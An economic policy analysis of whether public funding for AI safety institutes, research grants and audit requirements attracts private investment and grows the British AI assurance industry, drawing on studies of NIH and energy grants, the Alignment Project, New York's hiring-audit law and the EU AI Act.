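Public research can also make companies' own research more productive, whether or not they spend more on it. Medical research is a good place to look for this effect because of how the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) awards grants. Committees of scientists score the applications, and each institute funds them in order of rank until its money runs out. Applications just above and just below the cutoff are about equally good, so a research area gets extra money by luck when an unusually large share of its borderline applications lands above the cutoff.

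*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) compared research areas that received larger and smaller funding windfalls. An extra $10 million for a research area led to 2.7 more patents by private companies, although the 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to more than five. Over half of the extra patents were for diseases other than the one the grant targeted. On one estimate, the $10 million led to about $23 million in later drug sales, out of which companies had to cover the cost of developing, testing and making the drugs. *What Is the Payoff from Public R&D Investments?* (Ouellette, 2018) adds that the true return could be higher if companies often build on research they don't cite, or lower if they cite papers that did not influence them.

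ARI cites the NIH as a precedent, saying it raised the number of patents "without crowding out private investment". The study by Azoulay and colleagues doesn't quite support this, because it counts patents, not private spending. Complete crowding out is unlikely, since the total number of private patents in an area would not have risen if NIH money had simply replaced company research. But Azoulay and colleagues note that patents could increase even if companies spent less, for example because NIH-funded research showed them which projects to avoid.

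Small companies often have trouble raising money. The US Department of Energy gives small energy firms first-stage grants of up to $150,000 to test whether an idea works. Officials rank the applicants without knowing how many will get a grant, so firms just above and below the cutoff are comparable. Howell (2014) found that a first-stage grant raised a firm's chance of later receiving venture capital from 10% to 19%, with most of the effect coming within two years.

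On these figures, the government has to fund about 11 grants, or $1.7 million, to bring venture capital to one firm that would not otherwise have received it. If Britain gave out £10 million for assurance in grants of £150,000, and they worked equally well, about six additional firms would raise venture capital. That would be noticeable in an industry with 84 specialised firms, but far too few to account for billions of pounds of growth.

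Howell (2017), in *Financing Innovation*, concludes that the energy grants probably did not work by signalling quality to investors. The money itself seems to have mattered, and more so for firms that were short of it. Governments often hope, however, that a grant will also serve as an endorsement. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways, for instance, expect a well-publicised programme to make investors more confident.

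Giving each firm more money did not help much. First-stage winners could apply for a second grant of up to $1 million, though almost 40% did not. *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's NBER summary of her own research, reports that this larger grant had no measurable effect apart from a small increase in patents. Her 2019 analysis found that the small grants raised employment by about 19% and revenue by about 15%, while the larger ones had no significant effect on either. The comparison for the larger grants was cruder and probably biased in their favour, which makes the lack of an effect more striking.

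Howell's estimates do not measure total venture capital for energy. An investor who backs a grant winner may have less money for another energy company, so some of the gain may be displacement. She checked whether winners harmed losing applicants in the same programme, and they did not appear to.

### How long it takes for productivity to rise

A finance ministry that wants growth cares more about productivity than about research budgets. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that non-defence research raised American productivity, but the effects became clear only after 8 to 15 years. On that schedule, government spending in 2026 would raise productivity between 2034 and 2041, mostly after the British forecasts for the assurance industry end in 2035.

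The eventual returns were very high. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimate that increasing the stock of non-defence government research by 1% raises business output by about 0.06%. That stock is worth about 3.9% of GDP, so a 1% increase is about 0.04% of GDP, and each extra dollar of research capital adds roughly $1.50 of output a year. Across their methods, the annual return is between 140% and 210%. States and cities also built more roads and schools after research funding rose, so the economists subtracted the effect of this construction to avoid crediting it to research.

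Private research rose only slightly after these funding increases, so most of the productivity gain probably had other causes. Companies could use the results of public research, and universities produced more science and engineering PhDs. Public research can therefore be an excellent investment even if it attracts hardly any private money, and a high leverage ratio is a poor way to identify the programmes that raise growth.

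The evidence is less encouraging for defence research. Fieldhouse and Mertens found little sign that it raised productivity within 15 years, perhaps because secrecy keeps other companies from using the results, or because more of the money pays for product development than for basic research. Moretti and colleagues found a small gain. They estimated that the one-third increase in American defence research between 2001 and 2004 raised annual productivity growth by 0.005 percentage points.

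These are averages over many decades and very different programmes. NASA received most of the increase in non-defence funding that Fieldhouse and Mertens studied, followed by the NIH. Their results don't show that research on AI safety would earn a similar return.

### When the money goes into higher pay

Public money can raise research spending without producing more research. If the supply of qualified researchers is limited, employers competing for them will bid up their pay. A 1998 study by the economist Austan Goolsbee found that part of the public money for research goes to higher pay for researchers.

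Suppose a country has 1,000 AI safety researchers, all working for private companies at £100,000 a year, for a total of £100 million. The government then opens an institute with £10 million a year for salaries, and nobody new can enter the field in the short run. Pay rises by 10%, to £110,000. The institute employs 91 researchers, and the companies, still spending £100 million, can now afford only 909. A study of budgets would find no crowding out, even though the companies do 9% less research. If the companies had raised their budgets to keep their staff, the study would have found crowding in.

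How much this matters depends on how quickly new people can enter a field. Moretti and colleagues found that more public money was associated with many more research jobs and only somewhat higher pay, which suggests that researchers moved in from other industries or countries. Their causal estimates for jobs and pay were mostly too imprecise to confirm this. In Howell's study of energy firms, the small grants raised employment by 19% and average wages by about 11%. Wages may have risen partly because firms rewarded existing staff and partly because they hired more skilled people.

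Public money for AI safety research may or may not raise private research spending. Specialists are scarce, and although the much larger pool of machine learning engineers could probably learn the work in months or a few years, AI companies are competing for the same engineers. A government can reduce this problem by paying for training as well as research. Kraprayoon proposes a fellowship for early-career researchers in the United States, at about $40 million a year including a budget for small grants. This would increase the supply of researchers, but only after a delay.

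### How far the results carry over to AI safety

The largest difference between AI and the industries in these studies is the size of private budgets. In 2008 the NIH paid for 28% of American medical research, and drug and biotechnology companies paid for 52%. *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares $3.3 billion of federal non-defence funding for AI research in the 2025 financial year with more than $109 billion of private American investment in AI in 2024.

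With these two figures, the elasticity of 0.518 implies that each extra public dollar would attract about $17 of private money. This is not believable, because the $109 billion includes all investment, not just research, and nothing suggests that AI companies adjust their budgets in proportion to such small changes in public spending. The result shows only that an estimate from industries with more balanced funding does not apply when private spending is this dominant.

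CSIS argues that public and private AI research are complements, because governments pay for early ideas that companies later turn into products. The history of AI supports this, since federal agencies paid for much of the early work on neural networks and language processing. That history is a weaker guide to the effect of an extra grant today, because companies can now pay for a good deal of early research themselves. A grant to a rich developer is likely to free the company's own money for some other project. Howell's finding that grants do more for firms short of money suggests giving them to start-ups instead, and Kraprayoon's list suggests funding research that companies have little reason to do, whatever their budget.

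Open publication has mixed effects on private research spending. It is one of the main ways public research reaches companies, and it may be why civilian research in the United States has raised productivity more clearly than defence research. A drug company can patent the medicine it develops from published science, which gives it a reason to spend its own money on the next step. An assurance firm that turns a published test into a product, however, may soon face competitors selling much the same thing. Customers would benefit from lower prices, but firms would have less reason to invest.

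Moretti and colleagues found that public research funding in one country also raises private research in the same industry in other countries, especially those with similar technology. For AI safety, much of this extra research could take place in the United States, where the largest developers are.

Howell's result on small grants probably carries over best to AI assurance, because many specialised assurance firms are small and sell something investors find hard to judge. But her slides for the National Academies show that the grants' effect on venture capital was larger for hardware firms than for software firms, and most assurance products are software or services. However, the effect was largest for the youngest firms and firms without patents, which would favour assurance start-ups.

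A government could run the same test on its own assurance grants by ranking applicants, recording the ranks and following the firms that narrowly missed out. Howell's study covered more than 4,500 applicant firms over 18 years. Britain has only 84 specialised assurance firms, so even if all of them applied, the government might have to wait a long time for an answer.

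## What public AI safety institutes and funds have brought in so far

Public AI safety programmes have attracted some private support since AISI opened in November 2023, mostly in kind. The best-documented organisation to come out of AISI is a charity based largely in California. Growing an industry was never AISI's main purpose, so any effect on firms so far is mostly a by-product. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to help British assurance firms, but they say this would go beyond its remit as a security research body and would require a political decision.

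### What a new firm saves by using Inspect

An institute can make it cheaper to start an assurance firm by giving away software and publishing its test methods. It can train people who later found or join firms. It can also pay firms for research, which gives a young company income and a well-known customer.

AISI's main free tool is Inspect, an open-source framework for testing AI models. Suppose a firm wants to test whether a chatbot gives safe medical advice. The firm supplies a set of questions, a procedure for putting them to the chatbot, and a rule for scoring the answers. Inspect runs the test, applies the rule and records every exchange. To test a competing chatbot, the firm changes the model name and reruns the test. Without such a framework, its engineers would have to write code to connect to each developer's models, handle failed requests and store the results.

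Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, already use Inspect. They expect it to lower new firms' costs significantly but don't estimate by how much. If writing something similar would take two engineers six months, and each costs £100,000 a year, a firm would save £100,000 by using Inspect. If all 84 specialised British firms saved that much, they would save £8.4 million in total, or about 2% of one year's GVA for the group.

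The true saving is probably smaller, because a firm without Inspect could have used another free framework, such as the one the research group EleutherAI released several years earlier. AISI should therefore get credit only for what Inspect does better.

Inspect also doesn't reduce the firm's other costs. To test the hospital's imaging model, the firm still needs thousands of X-rays with confirmed diagnoses and someone who can judge whether a missed tumour matters. It also needs access to the model. The UK government found in its roadmap that assurance providers often can't get enough information about the systems they check, because customers want to protect commercial secrets or fear that sharing too much will make the system less secure.

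Cavanaugh and Camilleri think British firms would benefit most if Inspect became the industry standard, since these firms could hire people who already know it and could work with the team that develops it. This is plausible, but American firms can download the same code, so much of the benefit will go abroad. A common framework could also make it easier for buyers to compare test results, which might increase demand more than the savings increase supply.

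### The Alignment Project's private partners

The Alignment Project, AISI's international research fund, was meant from the start to bring in private money. It offered researchers grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services (AWS), and venture capital from private funders for companies with commercial products, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Anthropic was also to provide computing resources, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

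In February 2026 the fund grew from its original £15 million or so to £27 million and awarded its first 60 grants, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The new partners included OpenAI, Microsoft and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

That announcement doesn't give the private share of the £27 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million. If the total also includes the full £5 million in AWS credits, at least £10.6 million is private and at most £16.4 million is public, so the leverage ratio is at least 0.65 to 1. If the credits are separate, OpenAI's money alone gives a minimum of 0.26 to 1. The true ratio could be much higher, because other companies and several philanthropic funders also contributed. Some of the public money came from Canada and Australia, so the ratio for British taxpayers would be different.

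OpenAI's contribution is the easiest to assess for additionality. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes a $7.5 million grant that leaves the selection process unchanged and pays for more of the projects that reviewers had already vetted. The average grant was about £450,000, and AISI had funded only 60 of the 101 proposals it shortlisted, so OpenAI's money probably allowed the fund to support about 12 more projects.

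It is harder to say whether total private spending on safety research rose by £5.6 million, because OpenAI might otherwise have given the money to another programme or spent it on its own researchers. The grant is about 0.04% of what the company spent on research and development in 2025, so nobody could detect the difference in its accounts.

OpenAI's reasons for choosing the fund suggest that AISI had some influence. The company says AISI already had a process for awarding grants and a large pool of expert-reviewed proposals. A company that wants to support outside research would otherwise have to find and assess projects itself. A public institute can make private grants cheaper to give by doing this work once for every funder. This mechanism is more specific than investor confidence, and it could work even if the institute put little of its own money into the grants.

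The grants will probably do more for research than for British industry. Universities and non-profits in any country could apply, while companies faced additional terms, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*. More than 800 applications came from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The winning projects are in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. AISI's announcement highlights three of them. One is at LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, another is led by economists at Yale and MIT, and the third is at Stanford. The announcement doesn't mention any venture investment in a company.

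The private contributions may also be temporary. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute (AISI) said applications for a second round would open that summer. AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. If the partners don't give again, private spending will have risen for one round of grants and then fallen back.

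### Model credits for the AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the British government announced a much larger private contribution, to a new AI Biosecurity Lab. The lab will receive £100 million of public money and commitments of up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic will provide up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Model credits are prepaid use of a company's AI. *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) points out that the companies are therefore giving their own products rather than cash.

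On paper, the private contribution is twice the public one. But £200 million is presumably what a customer would pay for the credits, and providing them may cost the companies much less. Suppose the lab uses all the credits, running the models costs the companies 40% of the price, and the lab would otherwise have spent £50 million of its own budget on model use. The companies then bear a cost of £80 million. The lab has £50 million more to spend on scientists and equipment, plus £150 million of model use that it would not have paid for. The ratio of private to public money is 2 to 1 if measured by the price of the credits, 0.8 to 1 by the companies' cost, and 0.5 to 1 by the money the lab saves. If the lab uses only half of the credits, the companies' cost falls to £40 million.

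Some of this support might have been available without the lab. OpenAI will give access through what the Cabinet Office calls the Rosalind Biodefense programme, which suggests that the company would have helped some biosecurity researchers anyway. But the two companies committed the £200 million to the lab itself, and few British research groups could have used that many credits.

The credits are weak evidence of investor confidence, although HM Treasury calls them "a vote of confidence" in British leadership on AI talent and biological threats. An investor in a British company loses money if the company fails, but an AI company that gives away credits gets a prominent user and some goodwill from a government whether or not the British economy grows.

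The lab is also a borderline case of AI safety. Its first tasks are to detect biological threats earlier and speed up the development of vaccines and treatments. If it succeeds, the commercial benefits will probably go to life sciences companies such as Basecamp Research, a London firm and one of the lab's partners, and the assurance industry may not gain at all.

### Programmes without reported private money

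The AI Assurance Innovation Fund targets assurance firms more directly. The roadmap scheduled the first round of applications for spring 2026, to fund new ways to find and reduce the risks of highly capable AI. Under the roadmap, the fund might also pay to pilot assurance tools alongside new AI in the government's AI Adoption Hubs, where firms could try their products on real users. The roadmap doesn't mention private partners, so the £11 million is presumably all public. Shared equally among the 84 specialised firms, it would come to about £131,000 each, close to the maximum for the first-stage energy grants that helped small American firms raise venture capital.

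In the United States, ARI sees AI Forge, a programme from the military research agency DARPA, as a sign that the Trump administration considers assurance research a matter of national security. ARI doesn't report a budget for the programme or any private contributions to it, and still wants Congress to fund more research. Its argument is about security and reliable use of AI rather than creating an assurance industry.

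Singapore has concentrated on finding customers for testing firms. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that the government set up, ran a pilot in 2025 that matched companies using generative AI with specialist testers, then opened a sandbox for further tests. This could help with the problem DSIT found in Britain, where many potential buyers don't know what assurance services involve. However, the number of matches is a poor measure of lasting market growth, because companies may take part once and never buy another test.

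| Programme | Public money | Known private money | Form | Would it have existed anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | Part of £27 million | £5.6 million from OpenAI | Grant | Probably added about 12 projects to the fund; effect on OpenAI's total spending unknown |
| Alignment Project | Part of £27 million | Up to £5 million from AWS | Cloud credits | Unknown |
| AI Biosecurity Lab | £100 million | £100 million from OpenAI | Computing and model credits, model access | Some access perhaps available through an existing programme |
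| AI Biosecurity Lab | Same £100 million | Up to £100 million from Anthropic | Model credits, access, technical support | Unknown |
| AI Assurance Innovation Fund | £11 million | None mentioned in the roadmap | – | – |

### Organisations founded by former staff

Cavanaugh and Camilleri mention two firms, Apollo Research and Faculty AI, as part of the ecosystem around AISI. Both were founded before the institute, Faculty about nine years before, so AISI did not create them, though it may have helped them grow.

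Resolution, a non-profit that researches AI alignment, is a clearer case of people leaving AISI to start something new. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, and two other members of the alignment team that ran the Alignment Project. They teamed up with researchers from Timaeus, another alignment research group, and plan to employ 40 to 80 people within two years.

Resolution soon won a grant of up to $160 million from a single American philanthropic funder, according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Of this, $108 million is certain and $52 million depends on successful hiring and on computing needs. The whole grant is worth about £119 million, or two years of AISI's planned budget. The funder confirmed it six weeks after their first conversation.

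A government institute hired talented people, and within three years some of them had attracted more than $100 million. Britain cannot count all of that money as growth, for several reasons.

Irving had worked at OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain before he joined AISI, so he might have been able to raise money for a similar organisation without working for the government. AISI probably helped, though nobody can say how much of the $160 million depended on it. Resolution says one of the main reasons for the merger was that AISI's alignment team and Timaeus had experience of working together. AISI also gave Irving's team experience of running a large international fund.

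The money is philanthropy from Coefficient Giving, which expects research rather than a financial return. Coefficient Giving might otherwise have spent it on other AI safety work, so some of Resolution's growth may be displacement. Resolution doesn't sell assurance, and because it is a non-profit, DSIT's estimate of the assurance industry would exclude it even if it were based in London.

Most of the institute's office presence will be in Berkeley, with other researchers working remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere. Many of its jobs will therefore be outside the country whose taxpayers funded it.

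Venture investment in testing and assurance firms would be better evidence of industrial growth if one could separate the effect of public spending from the pull of the American market. According to Stanford University's AI Index, private investment in AI in 2024 was about $109 billion in the United States and $4.5 billion in Britain, a ratio of about 24 to 1. If American assurance start-ups also raised 24 times as much as British ones, investors would be following the AI industry, and Britain's larger safety institute would have made no visible difference. A ratio of 12 to 1 would mean that British assurance firms were raising twice as much as expected from the country's AI investment.

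Even the lower ratio could have another explanation. London has many banks, law firms and consultancies that know how to sell audits, and they might attract assurance investors without AISI. A stronger test would compare the change in Britain's share after AISI opened with the change in countries that did not increase their spending, though a single large deal could dominate the comparison because there are few specialised firms. Resolution is not a company, and its choice of Berkeley is only one case, but that choice fits the view that people and money go where the large AI developers are.

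### Competition for staff and customers

Organisations like AISI and Resolution can also make it harder for private firms to grow by hiring experts those firms need. AISI says it has recruited over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. That is less than 1% of the 12,572 people Frontier Economics counted in the British assurance industry, but most of those people could not do the same job, so AISI's share of the relevant experts is much larger.

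AISI pays less than private employers, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, so it did not attract these people with higher pay. Some may have wanted to leave a large developer anyway and might otherwise have joined an assurance firm. Others might have stayed where they were, in which case AISI brought more people into safety testing.

Resolution pays well above the usual rates for non-profits and universities, and it acknowledges that it may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers by recruiting people who could have founded other organisations. It also doesn't plan to take on early-career researchers who need a lot of mentoring, so in the short run it will draw on the existing pool of experts without doing much to enlarge it.

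Free government testing may also make it hard for private evaluators to compete. AISI tests the most advanced models before their release and doesn't charge the developers. A private evaluator that charges for the same test would have to offer something extra, such as a faster result or a report that the developer can show to customers.

AISI poses little risk to most of the industry because it tests a few very capable models for dangerous abilities and misuse, and won't check products such as a hospital's imaging software. It could even increase demand by showing that outside testers find real problems. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in advanced models before release. The firms most at risk are those that want to sell the same kind of test to the largest developers, who are also the customers with the most money.

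Cavanaugh and Camilleri advise AISI to do only what others can't, and give research funding as an example of work to avoid. The Alignment Project provides evidence both for and against this advice. It took up the time of AISI's scarce experts, but those experts also allowed OpenAI to support a dozen more projects without selecting them itself.

### The 17 days without early access

AISI relies on companies to share their models voluntarily, since it has no legal power to compel them. On 24 September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. The White House wanted to ensure that American systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).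 Kelly (2026) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that it was the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI.

The dispute ended after 17 days. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) describes the reversal as a sign of a softer approach to international work on AI safety.

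Seventeen days is too short to measure an effect on firms or investment, but the dispute revealed a risk for any growth strategy based on AISI. Early access helps AISI attract staff, and its recruitment material advertises its "priority access to top models". If AISI lost access for a year, it would probably find it harder to hire good researchers, and its test methods would fall behind the newest models. British firms that relied on those methods would then have less of an advantage.

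The Biosecurity Lab faces the same risk. The government announced it less than two weeks after the dispute ended, and two-thirds of the lab's headline funding consists of credits and access from the companies that the White House had just told to hold back their models. If Washington restricted access again, a cash grant would still be worth something, but credits for a model the lab wasn't allowed to use would be worthless until the restriction ended.

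Private testers may have even less bargaining power than a government. Resolution expects that some of the most advanced models will not be widely available until long after they are developed, and that companies will share them only with organisations that have invested heavily in security. It says a company may sometimes not be free to decide who gets access. This is one of Resolution's reasons for being large, since a large organisation can spread the cost of security over many projects. For a small firm, becoming secure enough to receive a model could cost much more than Inspect saves.

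### More tests with fewer people

AI is also changing how many people it takes to check software. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Anthropic's AI model Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. A computer can check such a proof step by step, so a customer doesn't have to trust the AI that wrote it. This kind of verification used to take experts years; the proof for the seL4 operating system kernel took 20 person-years.

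These proofs concern ordinary software. Nobody can yet prove in the same way that a large neural network will behave safely, and Resolution says it doesn't aim to. But AI can also write test questions, run experiments and look for patterns in the results, and these tasks make up much of AI assurance work.

If AI reduces the labour in each test by 80%, one person can do the testing that used to take five. Employment in the industry will then hold steady only if customers buy five times as many tests. They might, because lower labour costs should make tests cheaper and companies will have more AI systems to check. If the number of tests only triples, employment falls by 40%. Forecasts of assurance jobs that assume today's number of staff per pound of output may therefore be too high.

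Automation could also shift public spending from salaries to computing. Resolution wants to use large amounts of AI to help with its research, and the cost of this is part of its case for a single large organisation. It isn't confident that this will work in time, because AI models make mistakes that are hard to catch when research depends on judgment. People who can find those mistakes may become more valuable, while firms may need fewer people to run routine tests.

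### Measuring the growth effects

None of the government announcements of these programmes includes an official evaluation of their effect on growth. AISI's announcement of the 60 grants gives the numbers of applications, projects and partners. HM Treasury and the Cabinet Office report how much money the government and the companies have promised. The roadmap gives the size of the assurance industry in 2024, before most of this spending began.

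The Alignment Project would be a practical place to start an evaluation like Howell's study of energy grants. Expert reviewers assessed its 101 shortlisted proposals in depth, and 41 did not receive a grant. AISI could follow the funded and unfunded applicants and compare how many people they hire, how much other funding they raise and whether they start companies. OpenAI's late contribution probably paid for about 12 proposals that would otherwise have fallen just below the cutoff, and these would be the most suitable to compare with the best of the 41.

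## Demand created by audits, rules and government purchasing

A grant can support an assurance firm for its first year or two, but after that the firm needs customers. If the industry's main shortage is customers, a law requiring organisations to have their AI audited could do more for growth than a subsidy. If such a law made 1,000 organisations each buy a £20,000 audit every year, assurance firms would earn £20 million a year for as long as the law lasted, while Britain's £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund can pay out its money only once. The law would also cost taxpayers little, because the audited organisations would pay for the audits.

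The DRCF, a forum of British regulators, interviewed assurance providers for *Ensuring Trustworthy AI* (2024). The providers widely thought that regulators could help drive demand, though they have a commercial interest in such demand. Many also said that customers bought assurance mainly to protect their reputation, although laws were becoming more important. Some organisations would therefore buy audits even if no rule required it, so only the remaining sales would count as demand created by the rule.

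### From a legal duty to a useful test

Requiring organisations to buy audits doesn't ensure that they buy good ones. In the earlier example, the hospital bought no test because it couldn't tell a thorough one (which costs £100,000 and is worth £150,000 to the hospital) from a superficial one (which costs £20,000 and is worth nothing). If a law requires a certificate from any tester, the hospital will buy the superficial test because that is the cheapest way to comply. The assurance industry will earn £20,000, but patients will be no safer.

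Accreditation can change the result. If the law accepts certificates only from accredited testers, and the accreditation body admits only thorough ones, the hospital has to buy the £100,000 test and ends up £50,000 better off.

The accreditation body needs a standard to judge testers by, such as how many X-rays a test must include and how many missed tumours are too many. No tester wants to pay to work this out, because its competitors could use the answer too. A public laboratory can do the research and publish the results. *AI Assurance in Critical National Infrastructure* (Buckley, 2026), a summary of a techUK paper, reports that the National Physical Laboratory, which maintains Britain's measurement standards, has opened a Centre for AI Measurement for this kind of research.

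Providers told the DRCF that a law is hard to enforce without standards, and that assurance can become a box-ticking exercise if no enforceable law backs those standards. If they are right, fairly small public spending on tests and accreditation could make much larger private spending on audits worthwhile, but it might achieve little where nobody has to buy an audit.

### Six companies and their auditors

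On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks that each company should set up for its most advanced models:

- internal controls that monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems
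- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them again
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

Only the external auditor creates work for third-party assurance firms. The other layers may also create jobs, but those jobs will be inside the developers, which will then compete with assurance firms for the same specialists.

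The accord originally had no dates. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (The Jerusalem Post) reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to hire an auditor and form the internal team by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will only "aim" to have the board committees meet by the January date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. As of 6 December, none of the six companies appears to have named an auditor.

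The accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding, but *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that it has no clear penalties and that nobody has defined the "critical areas" the controls are supposed to monitor. A company could keep its promise by hiring an auditor in December and giving it a narrow task.

Six customers can't support a large industry. If each paid its auditor $20 million a year (an invented and probably generous figure), the contracts would total $120 million, about 4% of Gartner's estimate of this year's worldwide spending on securing AI. Some of that spending would not be new, because large developers already pay some outside evaluators. The accord could matter more if other companies copy it. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and a hospital or bank might later ask smaller developers to follow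 them.

Executives at two audit firms have complained that the accord doesn't specify who may do the audits. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance. She warns in *Schellman CEO* (2026) that two developers could both meet the commitment with assessments of very different rigour, leaving customers unsure how far to trust either. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN argues in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from being undercut.

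Both firms would gain from strict entry rules, which keep out cheaper competitors, but the complaint is still valid. The accord requires audits without requiring auditors to be accredited, so a developer that only wants to say it has been audited has no reason to pay for the thorough test.

### New York City's audits of hiring software

New York City has had a similar duty for longer, and it is legally binding. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated tools in hiring or promotion to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias. The audit must be less than a year old, and the employer must publish a summary of it and notify candidates. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) adds that the law covers companies anywhere in the world if they use such tools on city residents.

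The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each race and gender category. If a tool recommends 40% of the men who apply and 30% of the women, the impact ratio for women is 30 divided by 40, or 0.75.

The law created far fewer customers than its scope suggests. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites research that found only 19 published audits in the first six months. Even at $50,000 each, again a guess, they would have brought auditors less than $1 million. The 19 audits do not give a compliance rate, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. An employer with no published audit may be breaking the law, may not use such a tool, or may have decided that the law does not apply because a person makes the final choice.

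Breaking the law can also cost less than complying. Penalties start at $500 for a first violation and rise for later ones. If an audit costs $20,000 and an employer thinks it has a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the penalties would have to exceed $200,000 in total for the audit to be cheaper.

Employers that do comply may not learn much. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the rules leave open whether the audit covers only the tool or the whole hiring decision, and they allow an employer to leave out some historical data as long as it discloses this. The required calculation can also miss bias. Many tools give each candidate a score, and for these the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply:

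| Score | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | 50 | 0 |
| 60 | 0 | 50 |
| 40 | 50 | 50 |

The median is 50, and half of each group scores above it, so the impact ratio is a perfect 1.0. But if the employer interviews the 50 highest-scoring candidates, all of them will be men. An earlier draft of the rules compared average scores, which would have revealed the difference here (65 for men and 50 for women) but would miss others. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Local Law 144*, before enforcement began, that neither measure could reliably detect bias. They worked at Holistic AI, a London assurance company that stood to gain from more demanding audits, but anyone can check the arithmetic.

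A simple calculation is also easy to automate. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe a software tool that their audit firm, Eticas, built to help employers comply. When many firms can produce the required numbers with software, the price of an audit will fall towards the cost of running the software. A law that specifies an easy test is therefore unlikely to support a large or skilled industry, even if everyone obeys it.

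Supporters of mandatory audits can fairly reply that these are faults of one early law. A city could keep a register of covered employers, raise the fines and require a better calculation. But each change would require officials who understand the technology, so New York's experience supports publicly funding testing expertise before making audits compulsory.

### Europe's postponed duties

The European Union's AI Act should create more demand than New York's law, since it applies across 27 countries and to many uses of AI. Its strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which are those used for the sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, or in products that other EU laws in Annex I already regulate, such as medical devices.

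Before selling a high-risk system, a provider must show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Most providers of Annex III systems can do this themselves. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that only biometric systems in that annex, such as some facial recognition, need a third-party assessment, while all Annex I systems do. The hospital's imaging software would need an outside assessor, but a program that ranks job applicants would not. The Act will create a lot of compliance work, but much of it will therefore go to providers' own staff, lawyers and software companies.

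By early 2026, no national government had approved an assessor, known as a notified body, under the Act. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) reports that the European standards bodies had also missed their 2025 target for the technical standards that providers can follow to show compliance. A company can already get a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, but this doesn't count as compliance because it covers the organisation's management and not the individual system. A company trying to comply could easily pay for assurance that doesn't meet the Act's requirements.

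The Annex III duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amendment that came into force in July postponed them to December 2027, and the Annex I duties to August 2028. The delay gives the standards bodies more time but leaves assurance firms waiting for customers. Suppose a firm had hired staff to serve 50 Annex III providers, each paying £20,000 a year. If all 50 providers wait, the firm will lose about £1.3 million in revenue over the 16 months and must either pay its staff from savings or let them go.

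A law can raise sales well before it applies, because many customers probably won't wait until the last day. British providers told the DRCF in 2024 that they were already giving priority to work on the AI Act, two years before the original deadline. A postponement can also reduce sales immediately, and investors who have seen one deadline move may put less money into firms that depend on the next. A researcher could measure this effect by comparing firms that mainly sell AI Act compliance with firms that mainly sell other kinds of testing, before and after the EU announced the delay. A rise or fall in sales alone wouldn't show the effect, because the use of AI was growing quickly throughout.

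### Government as a customer

A government can also create demand without a new law, by buying assurance for the AI it uses. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) examines how this works in the British armed forces, intelligence agencies and police. The researchers, from the Alan Turing Institute's security centre and Imperial College London, drew on 15 interviews with officials and suppliers, enough to identify obstacles but not to estimate how much these organisations might spend.

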